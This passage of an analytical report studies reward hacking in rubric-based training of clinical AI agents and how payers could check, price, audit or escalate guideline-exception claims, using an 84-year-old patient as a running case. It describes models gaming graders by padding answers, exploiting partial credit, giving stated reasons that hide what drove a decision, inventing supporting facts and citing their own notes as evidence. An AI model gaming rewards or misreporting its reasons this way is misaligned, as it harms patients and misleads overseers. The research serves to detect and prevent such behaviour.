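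One subtype of the second error especially resembles an exception claim without a reason. In these cases, 16.6% of the total, the answer contained the main statement but lacked a required rationale, contrast or qualification. In one example, the verifier checked that the answer included a recommendation but not that it explained why the recommendation was necessary.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. The required content therefore mattered, but much less than it should have. If GPT-5.5 left some of that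 content in, the test overstates the graders' error.

If verifiers treat exception claims the same way, an agent could earn full points for withholding the drug from the 84-year-old without learning which findings justify the exception.

### When the verifier is right but the rubric is incomplete

Training with a strong verifier did not ensure better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong verifier against the original model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

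The judges without the rubric rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The design of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% were for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers nearly tripled in length. The researchers acknowledge that these patterns do not prove the cause.

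The instructions for judges who didn't see the rubric also favoured the original model, because they required judges to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is sensible for medical advice, but instructions with less emphasis on errors might have produced a smaller gap. On HealthBench conversations, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. HealthBench's rubrics put more weight on avoiding faults (22.5%), but the model had not trained on them, so the small drop doesn't show that such rubrics would prevent the problem.

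Better verification still roughly halved the loss in overall quality compared with the weak verifier. But a rubric that rewards content could encourage an agent to pad its exception claims. If citing the right reason earns points and citing a false one loses none, the agent could list falls, side effects, frailty and refusal for every patient, and one of them would often match.

### Changing how the points add up

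*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to scoring by weighted sum, which lets a model miss the most important criterion and make up the lost points by meeting several easy ones.

The researchers could see this incentive before training. They edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

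After training on the weighted sum, the model replied to "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. The reply failed both physician-written criteria for that case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and does not trigger a failure clause, such as one about delaying urgent care. Suppose withholding the third drug and citing the drop in blood pressure are separate criteria worth 3 points each. With a weighted sum, an answer that withholds the drug without citing the drop earns 3 points. If the two criteria form a group, it earns none.

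The table shows Qwen3-4B's scores, averaged over three runs for each trained version. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations. Appropriateness is the score on its physician consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
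| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the same criteria without rewriting them raised appropriateness by about 9 points, while shortening the answers barely changed it. This is good evidence that the way a rubric adds up points affects appropriateness. But every version in the table remained far less appropriate than the untrained model. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, so extra material can still raise the score, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Two judges who saw no rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved on the untrained model.

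The model scored higher on appropriateness (66.3) when it was trained to imitate answers that each had the highest rubric score of six candidates. It scored about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points. A rubric may therefore be safer for choosing training examples than as a reward.

Grouping could also cause grading errors with exception claims. It combines separate requirements into one compound criterion, and partial credit for compound criteria was the most common error in Mahmoud's runs. A verifier that overlooked the missing reason would then award all 6 points instead of 3.

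### Checking for content and varying the criteria

In Fan and Yoon's solution, the verifier gives each criterion separate scores for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's final score. An exception claim without its reason should therefore score low, even if the decision is right. However, the same verifier gives all three scores, so all three could be too high if it treats an unstated reason as stated.

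Their full method also revises unclear criteria and adjusts their weights during training. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score to 13.0 on the accuracy criteria of the harder part of HealthBench, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without these additions, reached 13.3. Each result comes from a single training run.

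Yang and colleagues instead left out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut would work every time. With about half the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from the stronger verifier late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1%. The share of criteria that the training verifier credited and the stronger one rejected fell only from 40.4% to 37.2%. The best score during training hardly changed (31.5%, compared with 31.2%), so a developer who stopped at the peak would have done about as well without this method.

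### Detecting the problem during training

Developers can't easily tell when that peak has passed, because the training reward keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second verifier. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns the rubric's requirements. In all four runs, it was narrowest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. Developers can use the signal to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which criteria the model has learned to exploit.

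Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately induced reward hacking so they would know its cause. They added a 0.5 bonus to the reward whenever an answer showed a chosen habit, such as self-praise or a particular phrase. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. Ordinary rubric training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

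The model exploited habits sooner if they had often appeared in good answers early in training. On HealthBench, it began exploiting a reassuring tone at step 68 but self-praise only at step 460. Exception claims might be easy to discover for the same reason, since even an unexplained claim can accompany the right decision for a frail patient. But six runs are too few to establish this pattern.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for hacking by comparing answers from different stages of training. It found the hacking in all six runs and estimated when it began to within 20 training steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each sampled stage separately missed the hacking in three runs. Because every run contained hacking, the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. The researchers tested mainly one small model, with one planted habit at a time. Their agent does not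 correct the reward.

False exception claims would probably be harder to detect than habits such as self-praise, which is visible in the wording of an answer. A false claim that a patient gets dizzy on standing can read exactly like a true one.

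## Should the reason for a deviation be checkable or free text?

If the reason given for a deviation is that the patient had a dizzy spell, an auditor cannot tell from the wording whether it was invented, but can compare the claim with a blood pressure reading. A reward scheme should therefore require a checkable reason wherever a valid exception would normally leave evidence. It also needs free text, because some of the best reasons for a deviation leave no evidence.

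A reason is checkable if it cites a fact from a source other than the claimant, such as an allergy entry from another hospital or a standing blood pressure that the monitor sent straight to the record. Free text such as "frail, would not tolerate more treatment" is only the claimant's assertion. A code picked from a list is easier to count than free text but no better verified. When an English practice enters the code for "patient unsuitable", the payment software accepts it without checking for evidence.

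Records often do contain checkable facts, as the Cardio-HIT reviewers showed when they confirmed most of the exceptions that software had found.

### What is an unverifiable claim worth?

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such messages become less informative as the interests of sender and receiver diverge.

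Their standard example can describe exception claims. Suppose the strength of the case for an exception, m, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The payer wants to give credit equal to m, while the doctor wants m + b, and each loses the square of the distance from the credit they prefer. The doctor can then send at most N messages with different meanings, where N is the largest whole number for which:

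2N(N − 1)b < 1

At b = 0.1, N is 2, so the doctor can tell the payer only whether the case is weak (below 0.3) or strong, and calls 70% of cases strong. At b = 0.25 or above, N is 1, and the payer learns nothing. A doctor or agent who cares only about having the claim accepted is in much the same position, so the payer can't tell from their free text whether the exception is valid. Doctors who also care about honesty or their patients can still convey useful information.

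*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. A sceptical buyer assumes the worst about anything a seller leaves out, so the seller with the best product shows the evidence. The seller with the next best product then has to do the same, or buyers will assume that product is no better than the rest, and so on down to the worst.

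By this argument, a payer can refuse an exception claim about postural hypotension if it comes without a standing reading. Honest claimants lose little, because they can supply one. But the argument assumes that the evidence exists, is easy to show and is of a kind the payer knows to expect. A patient's reluctance to take another tablet may leave no evidence. A claimant with several standing readings could also show only the one that supports the claim, and a payer who didn't know about the others would not be suspicious.

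### What clinicians record

Studies of overridden alerts show what doctors write or select when software asks them for a reason. Few of these doctors stood to earn anything from the reason they gave, so the studies mostly measure haste and poorly designed lists, not strategic exclusion.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock et al., 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. In 37.7% of them, doctors selected no reason. In another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. They entered free text in 0.3% of cases, and about two-thirds of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

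Many of these decisions may still have been right, so a missing reason is weak evidence of a bad decision. Pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79.5% appropriate. That share does not apply to all 4.2 million, because the sample included similar numbers from most types of alert. In the Harvard practices described in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors selected "other" without explanation for 80 of the 496 overrides, and a reviewer found a potential reason in the notes for 70 of those.

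The Harvard researchers also checked whether the coded reasons were accurate, using only overrides they had already judged appropriate.

| Reason selected | Overrides checked | Share that the record supported |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 78 | 80.8% |
| Will adjust the dose as recommended | 35 | 60.0% |
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 35.5% |

An auditor could check the first reason on the day of the override because it concerns the past, but the other two are promises, which nobody can check until later. Even the 80.8% is generous, because the test was whether the patient had been taking the newer drug for long enough, not whether side effects had occurred.

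Promises were also common in a trial much closer to the case of the 84-year-old. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease, whose average age was 74. Doctors overrode it 742 times and had to select a reason each time. In 650 cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible next steps, but they don't explain why the patient should go without the drug. The only other choices were a different dose and "other", so the 84-year-old's doctor would have had no suitable code.

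Doctors could also close the alert by selecting "remind me next visit", which required no justification. They did so 182 times, sometimes at several visits in a row. The researchers suggest that this may have been a workaround. Requiring good reasons for exceptions could likewise push claimants towards any option that doesn't require them.

### What codes miss

The doctors in that trial also typed 98 comments. One wrote "pt is elderly and within range of SBP <160", meaning the patient's systolic pressure met a looser target. Others wrote that the patient refused, that readings at home were excellent or that a recommended drug had previously caused dangerous swelling. Another entered only "x". The useful comments contain much of the information a reviewer would need about a patient like the 84-year-old, and none of the codes covered that information.

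Free text can also reveal that the rule itself is wrong. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) read doctors' override comments and found malfunctions in 26% of all active alert rules in their system. A payer who accepted only coded reasons could mistake a broken indicator for a large number of unusual patients.

The main practical objection to free text is its volume. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, counted 85,886 comments in one year at a single US medical centre. They had GPT-4 and two physicians summarize the comments on eight alerts. Experts who did not know who wrote each summary rated GPT-4's more complete and about equally accurate. GPT-4 therefore makes it practical to find common reasons in free text, but its summaries do not show whether the comments are true.

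Some common reasons can become conditions that software checks. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes doctors who overrode warnings about two drugs that can each disturb the heart's rhythm. They overrode them when the patient's ECG was normal or when they had already arranged another one. The paper recommends that the software read the ECG result, which would make many of these overrides unnecessary.

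Reasons also have to reach the right person. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that some doctors deferred to someone else, although other users often cannot see override reasons. If a GP excepts a patient because a cardiologist is responsible, the cardiologist may never find out.

### Does an agent's stated reason explain its decision?

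A language model can write a fluent reason for every exception it claims, so it won't leave the free-text box empty or type "x". But the reason it gives may not be what led to the decision.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models, most of them fairly small, answer 150 medical exam questions and list the clinical facts behind each answer. When the researchers removed each fact from the question and asked again, the answer changed for only 23.3% of the facts. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on three commercial models from 2025. Removing a reasoning step changed the answer about 10% of the time.

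These tests probably understate how much the stated reasons mattered. The 84-year-old's falls and her drop in blood pressure both count against a third drug, so a sound decision might not change if one of them were deleted. This may also explain why removing a fact in Bolla's study changed wrong answers more often than correct ones (39.8% against 21.2%). The researchers themselves suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

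Another experiment by Afolabi and colleagues is more convincing because the researchers knew what had influenced the models. Without a hint, the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. When the prompt included a hint naming a wrong option, they chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it in about half of these cases. An agent that had learned to claim exceptions because it was rewarded for them might similarly give a clinical reason and leave out the reward.

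However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, models' explanations of their own answers help others predict the models' behavior. About 7% of the explanations from frontier models were highly misleading, meaning that they led every model that was making predictions to predict wrongly. For two small models, the share was about 15%.

An auditor can judge a single claim without knowing why the agent made it. If the 84-year-old's blood pressure really falls when she stands and she gets dizzy, the exception is valid. The agent's motive matters for the next patient, who may not have those findings. Developers can test for it by giving the agent the same case with a normal standing reading and no dizziness or falls, which payers cannot do with doctors. If the agent still claims the exception, those findings were not the reason.

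### Plausible reasons and invented facts

A plausible explanation can also mislead the verifier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, including medical ones. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. When the same answers came with a short justification, they rejected 29.7%. On medical questions, the rate fell from 36.5% to 27.1%.

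The judges also rejected fewer correct answers (12.6%, down from 23.3%), so they had become more lenient without clearly getting better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain ones, while generic text that did not support the particular answer had almost none. An agent could therefore benefit from giving an ordinary, specific reason, without learning to manipulate. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, resisted the effect in the main test, though explanations swayed Luna on a second set of images. The study did not involve patient records, where a verifier might be able to look up a fact more easily.

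How often models invent such facts depends on the task. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested letters asking insurers to approve treatments, which are very similar to exception claims. It found no invented clinical facts in 135 letters, but the prompts had supplied all the information the letters needed. The paper leaves open what would happen with incomplete records, when an agent would have the most reason to invent missing facts.

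Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, examined the reasoning that four models gave for their answers. On exam questions, 15.3% of GPT-5.4-mini's statements and 29.7% of a small Llama model's were false or unsupported. The reference material could neither confirm nor refute most of those from GPT-5.4-mini, so some may have been true. On questions about real discharge notes, the researchers counted only statements that contradicted the notes or one another. They would not have counted a fall that a model invented if the notes never mentioned falls, yet this kind of error matters most for an exception claim.

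Another model reading the claims may not catch such inventions. According to the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), model judges are poor at detecting invented content in clinical summaries.

### Letting a program apply the rule

A scheme can avoid some of these problems by not asking a model whether a reason is good enough. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, built a system called MedDEx that divides the work as follows:

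1. A language model reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed list of facts.
2. A program calculates anything the guideline defines, such as the stage of a cancer, and follows the guideline's branches to a decision.
3. The model writes a recommendation based on that decision.

The researchers tested the second step on lung cancer cases. Given the same facts, the program chose the treatment scenario that matched the clinicians' plan in 79.9% of cases, while a model with the best of several prompts matched it in 59.5%. The program's advantage depended on its input. In another test, agreement was 67.0% when the program calculated the stage itself from facts the model had extracted, but only 24.7% when it received a free-text description of the patient and a stage the model had predicted.

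For the 84-year-old, a similar program would subtract her standing pressure from her sitting pressure and compare the result with 20 mmHg. The agent could not argue that a drop of 8 mmHg was close enough. But in MedDEx a model extracts the facts, and an agent that gained from exceptions might learn to extract those facts wrongly, so the program should take the readings directly from the record where it can.

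Lu and colleagues tested only small models and measured agreement with guidelines and clinicians' plans, not benefit to patients. Their results support using programs to apply written conditions, including exceptions with clear criteria, but don't show that anyone can write all the necessary exceptions in advance.

### Reasons that resist checking

A rule that accepts only checkable reasons would bring back the harmful compliance that exceptions are meant to prevent, because some excellent reasons to depart from a guideline are hard to check. A patient may refuse a drug because she would rather risk a stroke than feel unsteady for the rest of her life. A doctor who has known her for years may see that she is declining before any test shows it.

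Suppose doctors make 150 claims, of which 100 are valid, and that 60 of the valid claims and 5 of the false ones come with a checkable fact. If a payer requires a checkable fact, it accepts 5 false claims instead of 50, but it also refuses 40 valid ones. If doctors follow the guideline whenever a claim is refused, the requirement helps patients overall only if a false exception does more than about 0.89 times (40/45) as much harm as following the guideline for a patient who should have been an exception.

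Some of these reasons can be made partly checkable. A patient can confirm her refusal directly, by text message or to someone outside the practice. This is better evidence than the doctor's note, but it doesn't show that she understood the choice or that the doctor described it fairly. When the reason is overall clinical judgement, a second clinician could assess the patient before reading the first one's reasons. If the two agreed, that would be stronger evidence than the first clinician's word alone, though not proof.

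A claim can look checkable even when the claimant produced the evidence. Suppose an agent writes the notes of a consultation, enters "dizzy on standing" and later cites that entry to justify a deviation. A checker would find the entry, but it would add no support to the agent's claim. Doctors can do the same, but an agent that drafts every note could do it for thousands of patients. A scheme should record who or what created each entry, and should not count an agent's own notes as independent evidence.

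Even genuine measurements can mislead if whoever claims the exception decides when to stop measuring. If a patient without postural hypotension has a 10% chance of showing a 20 mmHg drop on any one test, five independent tests give a 41% chance of at least one such result (1 − 0.9⁵). The blood pressure monitor should send every reading to the record, not only the one the agent cites.

### A combined form for the 84-year-old

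The form below combines a code, a pointer to evidence, free text and a finding that would defeat the claim. Its details are invented.

| Part | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Further treatment likely to cause harm: blood pressure falls on standing | Tells the software which evidence to look for |
| Evidence | Readings of 172/84 sitting and 152/76 standing, sent by the monitor; ambulance report of a fall in January | Lets a program or auditor compare the claim with independent facts |
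| Free text | "Dizzy on standing and holds on to furniture. Two falls this winter. Understands the stroke risk and wants no third drug." | Explains the trade-off to a reviewer |
| Defeating finding | A drop of less than 20 mmHg, without dizziness, on two later days | Ends the exception and prompts the doctor to reconsider the drug |

The program should check the evidence before any model or person reads the free text, because a plausible explanation can make a judge more lenient. If an agent submitted the same form for the robust 81-year-old, the claim would fail at once, because his blood pressure doesn't fall on standing. For the man who forgets his tablets, the agent would have no evidence to cite. A claim based only on free text should go to a human reviewer rather than fail automatically, because the patient might have an unusual but valid reason.

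The reviewer then has to read the free text critically. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, suggest separating documented findings, inferences and general medical knowledge. Under their rubric, which they have not yet tested, an undocumented finding about a patient counts as unsupported even if it is plausible. The 84-year-old's drop in blood pressure is a documented finding, and the prediction that a third drug would make her fall is an inference that a reviewer can accept or dispute.

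An auditor can search the whole record for the defeating finding, including readings that the claimant left off the form. The scheme should set this finding for each code, because a claimant could otherwise choose one that would never occur. It should also set a date for the next standing reading, since a doctor who never measures the patient again will never find that the drop has gone. Two later readings are better than one for this patient, because her drop is at the threshold.

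The form also has to be quick to complete. If an honest exception takes ten minutes to record and a prescription takes one, doctors have another reason to prescribe the drug. The Saudi data also suggest what doctors may type if software asks for reasons too often. When the doctor selects the code, the software could fill in the readings and the defeating finding, so that the doctor only has to write the free text.

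## How can a scheme price, check or escalate exception claims?

A reward scheme can deduct some reward for each exception claim, audit a sample of claims, send claims to a clinician for review, or limit their total number. Audits and clinical review can separate valid claims from false ones if there is good evidence. Deductions and limits treat all claims alike, so they discourage valid claims as well as false ones unless the claimant already prefers to claim for the right patients. Nobody appears to have tested any of these four methods on a clinical agent that could gain from false exception claims.

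### A charge for every claim

The simplest charge is a fixed amount, c, for each claim. Take the agent that earns 1 if a patient reaches the target, loses λ if the patient misses it and earns e for a claim. The charge lowers the reward for a claim to e − c, so claiming pays better than following the guideline when the patient's chance of reaching the target, q, satisfies:

q < (λ + e − c) / (1 + λ)

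At λ = 1 and e = 0.2, a charge of 0.3 lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.45. The agent stops claiming exceptions for patients with a chance between 45% and 60%, whether or not those exceptions are valid. It still claims one for the man who forgets his tablets, whose chance is 40%. The 84-year-old who gets dizzy has a chance of 80%, so she gets the harmful drug with or without the charge.

If an English practice has 70 of 100 patients at target, it earns about £50 by claiming an exception for a patient who is not at target, and about £71 by bringing her to target with a third drug. Charging the practice £50 per claim would remove the profit from false claims. It would also mean that the practice earns £71 more from the drug than from an honest exception, up from £21 more without the charge.

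The charge costs practices with the sickest patients the most. At £50 per exception, an honest practice with 20 valid exceptions pays £1,000, while one with 5 pays £250. Even if the payer returns the money in equal shares of £625, the practice with sicker patients ends up £375 worse off and the other £375 better off.

A price can still work if the claimant values valid exceptions more than false ones. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) gives the example of a good that should go to someone only when that person values it highly. A price between the low and high valuations achieves this, however often the high valuation occurs. Suppose a doctor who cares about patients values a valid exception at 3 and a false one at 1. A charge of 2 then stops the false claims and leaves the valid ones. But the same charge would also stop a valid claim that the doctor values at only 1.5, and would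 let through a false claim worth 2.5 to a practice just short of full payment.

An agent trained only on its score has no preference for valid exceptions. If valid and invalid claims each add 1 point to its score, a charge of 2 points per claim stops all of them and a charge of 0.5 stops none.

Ideally, a scheme would penalize only false claims. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) describes a model by Navin Kartik in which the penalty for a lie grows with its distance from the truth and an honest report carries no penalty. Doctors with a conscience may already face a penalty like this. To impose it on anyone else, a scheme has to find out which claims are false.

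### Auditing a sample

Suppose a false claim gains the claimant g. An auditor checks each claim with probability a and detects a false one with probability s, called the sensitivity. A claimant whom the auditor catches loses the gain and pays a fine, F. The audit rate needed to deter false claims follows in three steps:

1. The auditor catches a false claim with probability a × s.
2. The claimant's average gain is therefore (1 − as)g − asF.
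3. This is zero or less when a ≥ g / (s(g + F)).

With g = 1, F = 4 and s = 0.8, the auditor has to check 1/(0.8 × 5), or 25%, of claims. The table shows how the rate depends on the fine.

| Fine | Share of claims to audit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 125% (impossible) |
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 19 | 6.25% |

Cancelling the gain without a fine never deters false claims here, even if the auditor checks every claim, because the auditor misses a fifth of the false ones.

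Auditors also make mistakes about honest claims. If an auditor wrongly rejects a valid claim with probability r, an honest claimant loses a × r × (g + F) on average. At the lowest audit rate that deters false claims, this simplifies to:

average loss per honest claim = g × r / s

With r = 0.1 and s = 0.8, the loss is 0.125, an eighth of the claim's value. Out of 1,000 honest claims, the auditor checks 250 and wrongly rejects 25. The claimant loses 5 on each wrong rejection.

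The fine does not appear in this formula. A payer who raises it from 4 to 19 can do a quarter as many audits, but honest claimants still lose the same amount on average. About 6 of them lose 20 each, instead of 25 losing 5 each. A large hospital could absorb a loss of 20 more easily than a small practice, which might stop claiming exceptions altogether.

The quality of the evidence affects honest claimants much more than the size of the fine does. In the next table, g is still 1 and F is still 4, and the error rates are invented.

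| Evidence for the claim | Sensitivity | Valid claims wrongly rejected | Audit rate needed | Average loss per honest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing blood pressure sent by the monitor | 0.95 | 2% | 21% | 0.02 |
| Mixed notes and measurements | 0.80 | 10% | 25% | 0.13 |
| Free-text judgement only | 0.50 | 30% | 40% | 0.60 |

With free text alone, the audit removes 60% of an honest claim's value. If auditors rejected valid claims as often as false ones, honest claimants would gain nothing by claiming.

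### Where the idea of auditing claims comes from

Economists call this problem costly state verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies two parties who share a risk when only one of them can see the outcome directly. The other needs an audit, which uses up resources. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract requires an audit only when the informed party reports a bad outcome. For example, a firm makes a fixed payment on its bonds and is audited only if it declares bankruptcy. Similarly, an insured person pays a premium and has to prove a loss only when filing a claim.

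An exception claim is also a report of a bad outcome, and a payer can save money by auditing only those reports. However, this misses patients who received a drug they should not have had. If the 84-year-old takes the third drug, she counts as a success, so an auditor who looks only at exceptions will never see her record. A payer who cares about harmful compliance also has to check some of the successes, starting with treated patients whose blood pressure falls when they stand.

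Townsend also showed that auditing claims at random can be better than always auditing them, because the threat of an audit keeps people honest while most claims avoid the cost of one. If the penalty can be severe enough, the audit rate can be close to zero. This matches the formula above, but Townsend assumed that audits make no mistakes. If auditors can wrongly reject honest claims, a severe penalty is much less attractive.

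Later researchers studied cases closer to a payment scheme for doctors. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* lists several, including work by Border and Sobel on choosing payments and audit rates together, and by Estornell and colleagues on how to use a limited number of audits. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) covers schemes that cannot use money and can punish only lightly. It also distinguishes audits before a decision from audits afterwards. Auditing an exception after treatment changes only the payment, whereas auditing it before treatment can protect the patient from a bad decision, but can also lead the doctor to prescribe a harmful drug if the audit is mistaken.

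*Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) describes a rule by Ben-Porath and colleagues for allocating a good that several people want. The rule names a default recipient, who gets the good without any check unless somebody else reports a strong enough case. A payer could similarly audit only the claims that would change a payment. In the English scheme, it could skip practices that are already above the upper threshold.

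### Why a fine works differently in training

A fine can deter doctors who have only read about it, but a model learns about it only when training imposes it. If audits cover 25% of claims and detect 80% of the false claims they examine, one false claim in five leads to a fine. At an audit rate of 1%, it would be one in 125, and training might reinforce false claims many times before the first fine.

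A larger penalty may not make up for this, because standard GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which can erase the difference between a rare small penalty and a rare large one.

Developers can avoid the problem by checking every claim during training, at least on cases that a panel has already judged. With a = 1 and s = 0.8, a fine of 0.25 is enough to deter a false claim that gains 1. Fines don't change the model's behaviour after training ends, so audits of a deployed agent are useful only because the developer or hospital can act on the results.

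### When an audit moves the problem elsewhere

A claimant who can't gain from false exceptions may find another way to improve their score. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which hospital teams can respond to payment rules by exaggerating how ill patients are in the billing codes, choosing easier patients, delaying treatment, changing their effort or changing whom they treat first. When audits stopped the exaggerated coding, the simulated teams chose easier patients more than twice as often.

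The teams in the simulator follow formulas based on health economics, so the result shows what those theories predict, not how often real hospitals behave this way. Wang and colleagues then had a language model search for better payment rules. It found a set that eliminated exaggerated coding and halved the number of rejected patients while keeping most of the hospital's funds. But the model could also adjust parts of the formulas for the teams' behaviour, so this result doesn't show that new rules alone would have the same effect.

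If a payer audited exception claims strictly, a practice could avoid claiming an exception for the 84-year-old by changing her frailty code to remove her from the indicator, giving her the drug, or discouraging patients like her from registering. An audit therefore has to cover exclusion codes and patients who leave the practice as well as exceptions.

### Letting a clinician decide

Escalation gives the decision to a clinician, who can question or examine the patient, while an auditor may see only the record. But it takes a lot of clinicians' time. If an agent handles 1,000 patients a week and escalates 28% of them, the share reported for Utah's prescription renewal system, clinicians must review 280 cases. At ten minutes each, that takes about 47 hours a week.

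The agent also has a reason to escalate too often. If escalation earns a fixed reward, it gives the agent the same incentive as an unchecked exception claim, so the agent learns to hand over hard cases, which are not necessarily the ones that need a doctor.

One way to prevent this is to pay nothing for escalation. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, did so for customer-service agents whose software tools sometimes failed. In some tasks the agent could recover by trying again, in others it had to switch to another tool, and in the rest every route was blocked, so it should have escalated. The reward was:

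- efficiency × repetition factor, if the agent completed the task
- 0.3 × share of required actions taken × repetition factor, if it did not

Efficiency is 1 for up to 12 steps and then falls. The repetition factor drops to 0 if the agent makes the same call four times. An agent that takes half the required actions and then escalates earns 0.15, while one that finishes within 12 steps earns 1. A correct escalation earns nothing extra. The researchers left out a reward for stopping because it could have taught the agent to stop too soon.

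The agent learned when to escalate mainly from written instructions and practice on impossible tasks. Its escalation rate rose from 23.7% before it saw such tasks to 33.3% in later phases. Chen and colleagues set up the last phase to end early if the agent kept escalating too often. They do not treat the increase as evidence of better judgement, and their final tests included only tasks the agent could complete.

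This reward would be a poor fit for the 84-year-old's case. If reaching the blood pressure target counted as completing the task, prescribing the third drug would earn at least 0.8 on average, while escalating could earn at most 0.3. A retail agent that stops early usually leaves a customer without help, but not completing the task is the right decision for this patient.

A better reward would depend on what the clinician decides. Suppose an escalated claim earns 0.9 if the clinician accepts the exception and loses 0.5 if the clinician refuses it. If p is the probability of acceptance, escalating earns on average:

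0.9p − 0.5(1 − p)

At p = 0.9, the agent earns 0.76 for escalating the 84-year-old's case, compared with 0.6 for giving her the drug at λ = 1. At p = 0.1, it loses 0.36 for escalating the case of the man who forgets his tablets, compared with 0.2 for treating him. The right decision now has the higher reward in both cases.

This depends on clinicians refusing bad claims. If they accept more than about 21% of claims like the one for the man who forgets his tablets, the agent gains by escalating his case too. Clinicians who are short of time may defer to the agent. If nine in ten escalated claims are valid, a clinician who accepts every claim is right 90% of the time and may never notice a problem. A hospital could measure deference by putting known false claims in the clinicians' queue.

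### Limiting the total

A quota limits how many exceptions a practice or agent can claim, without checking any of the claims. A doctor with ten exceptions for 100 patients has to decide who needs them most, and a doctor who cares about patients will choose people like the 84-year-old.

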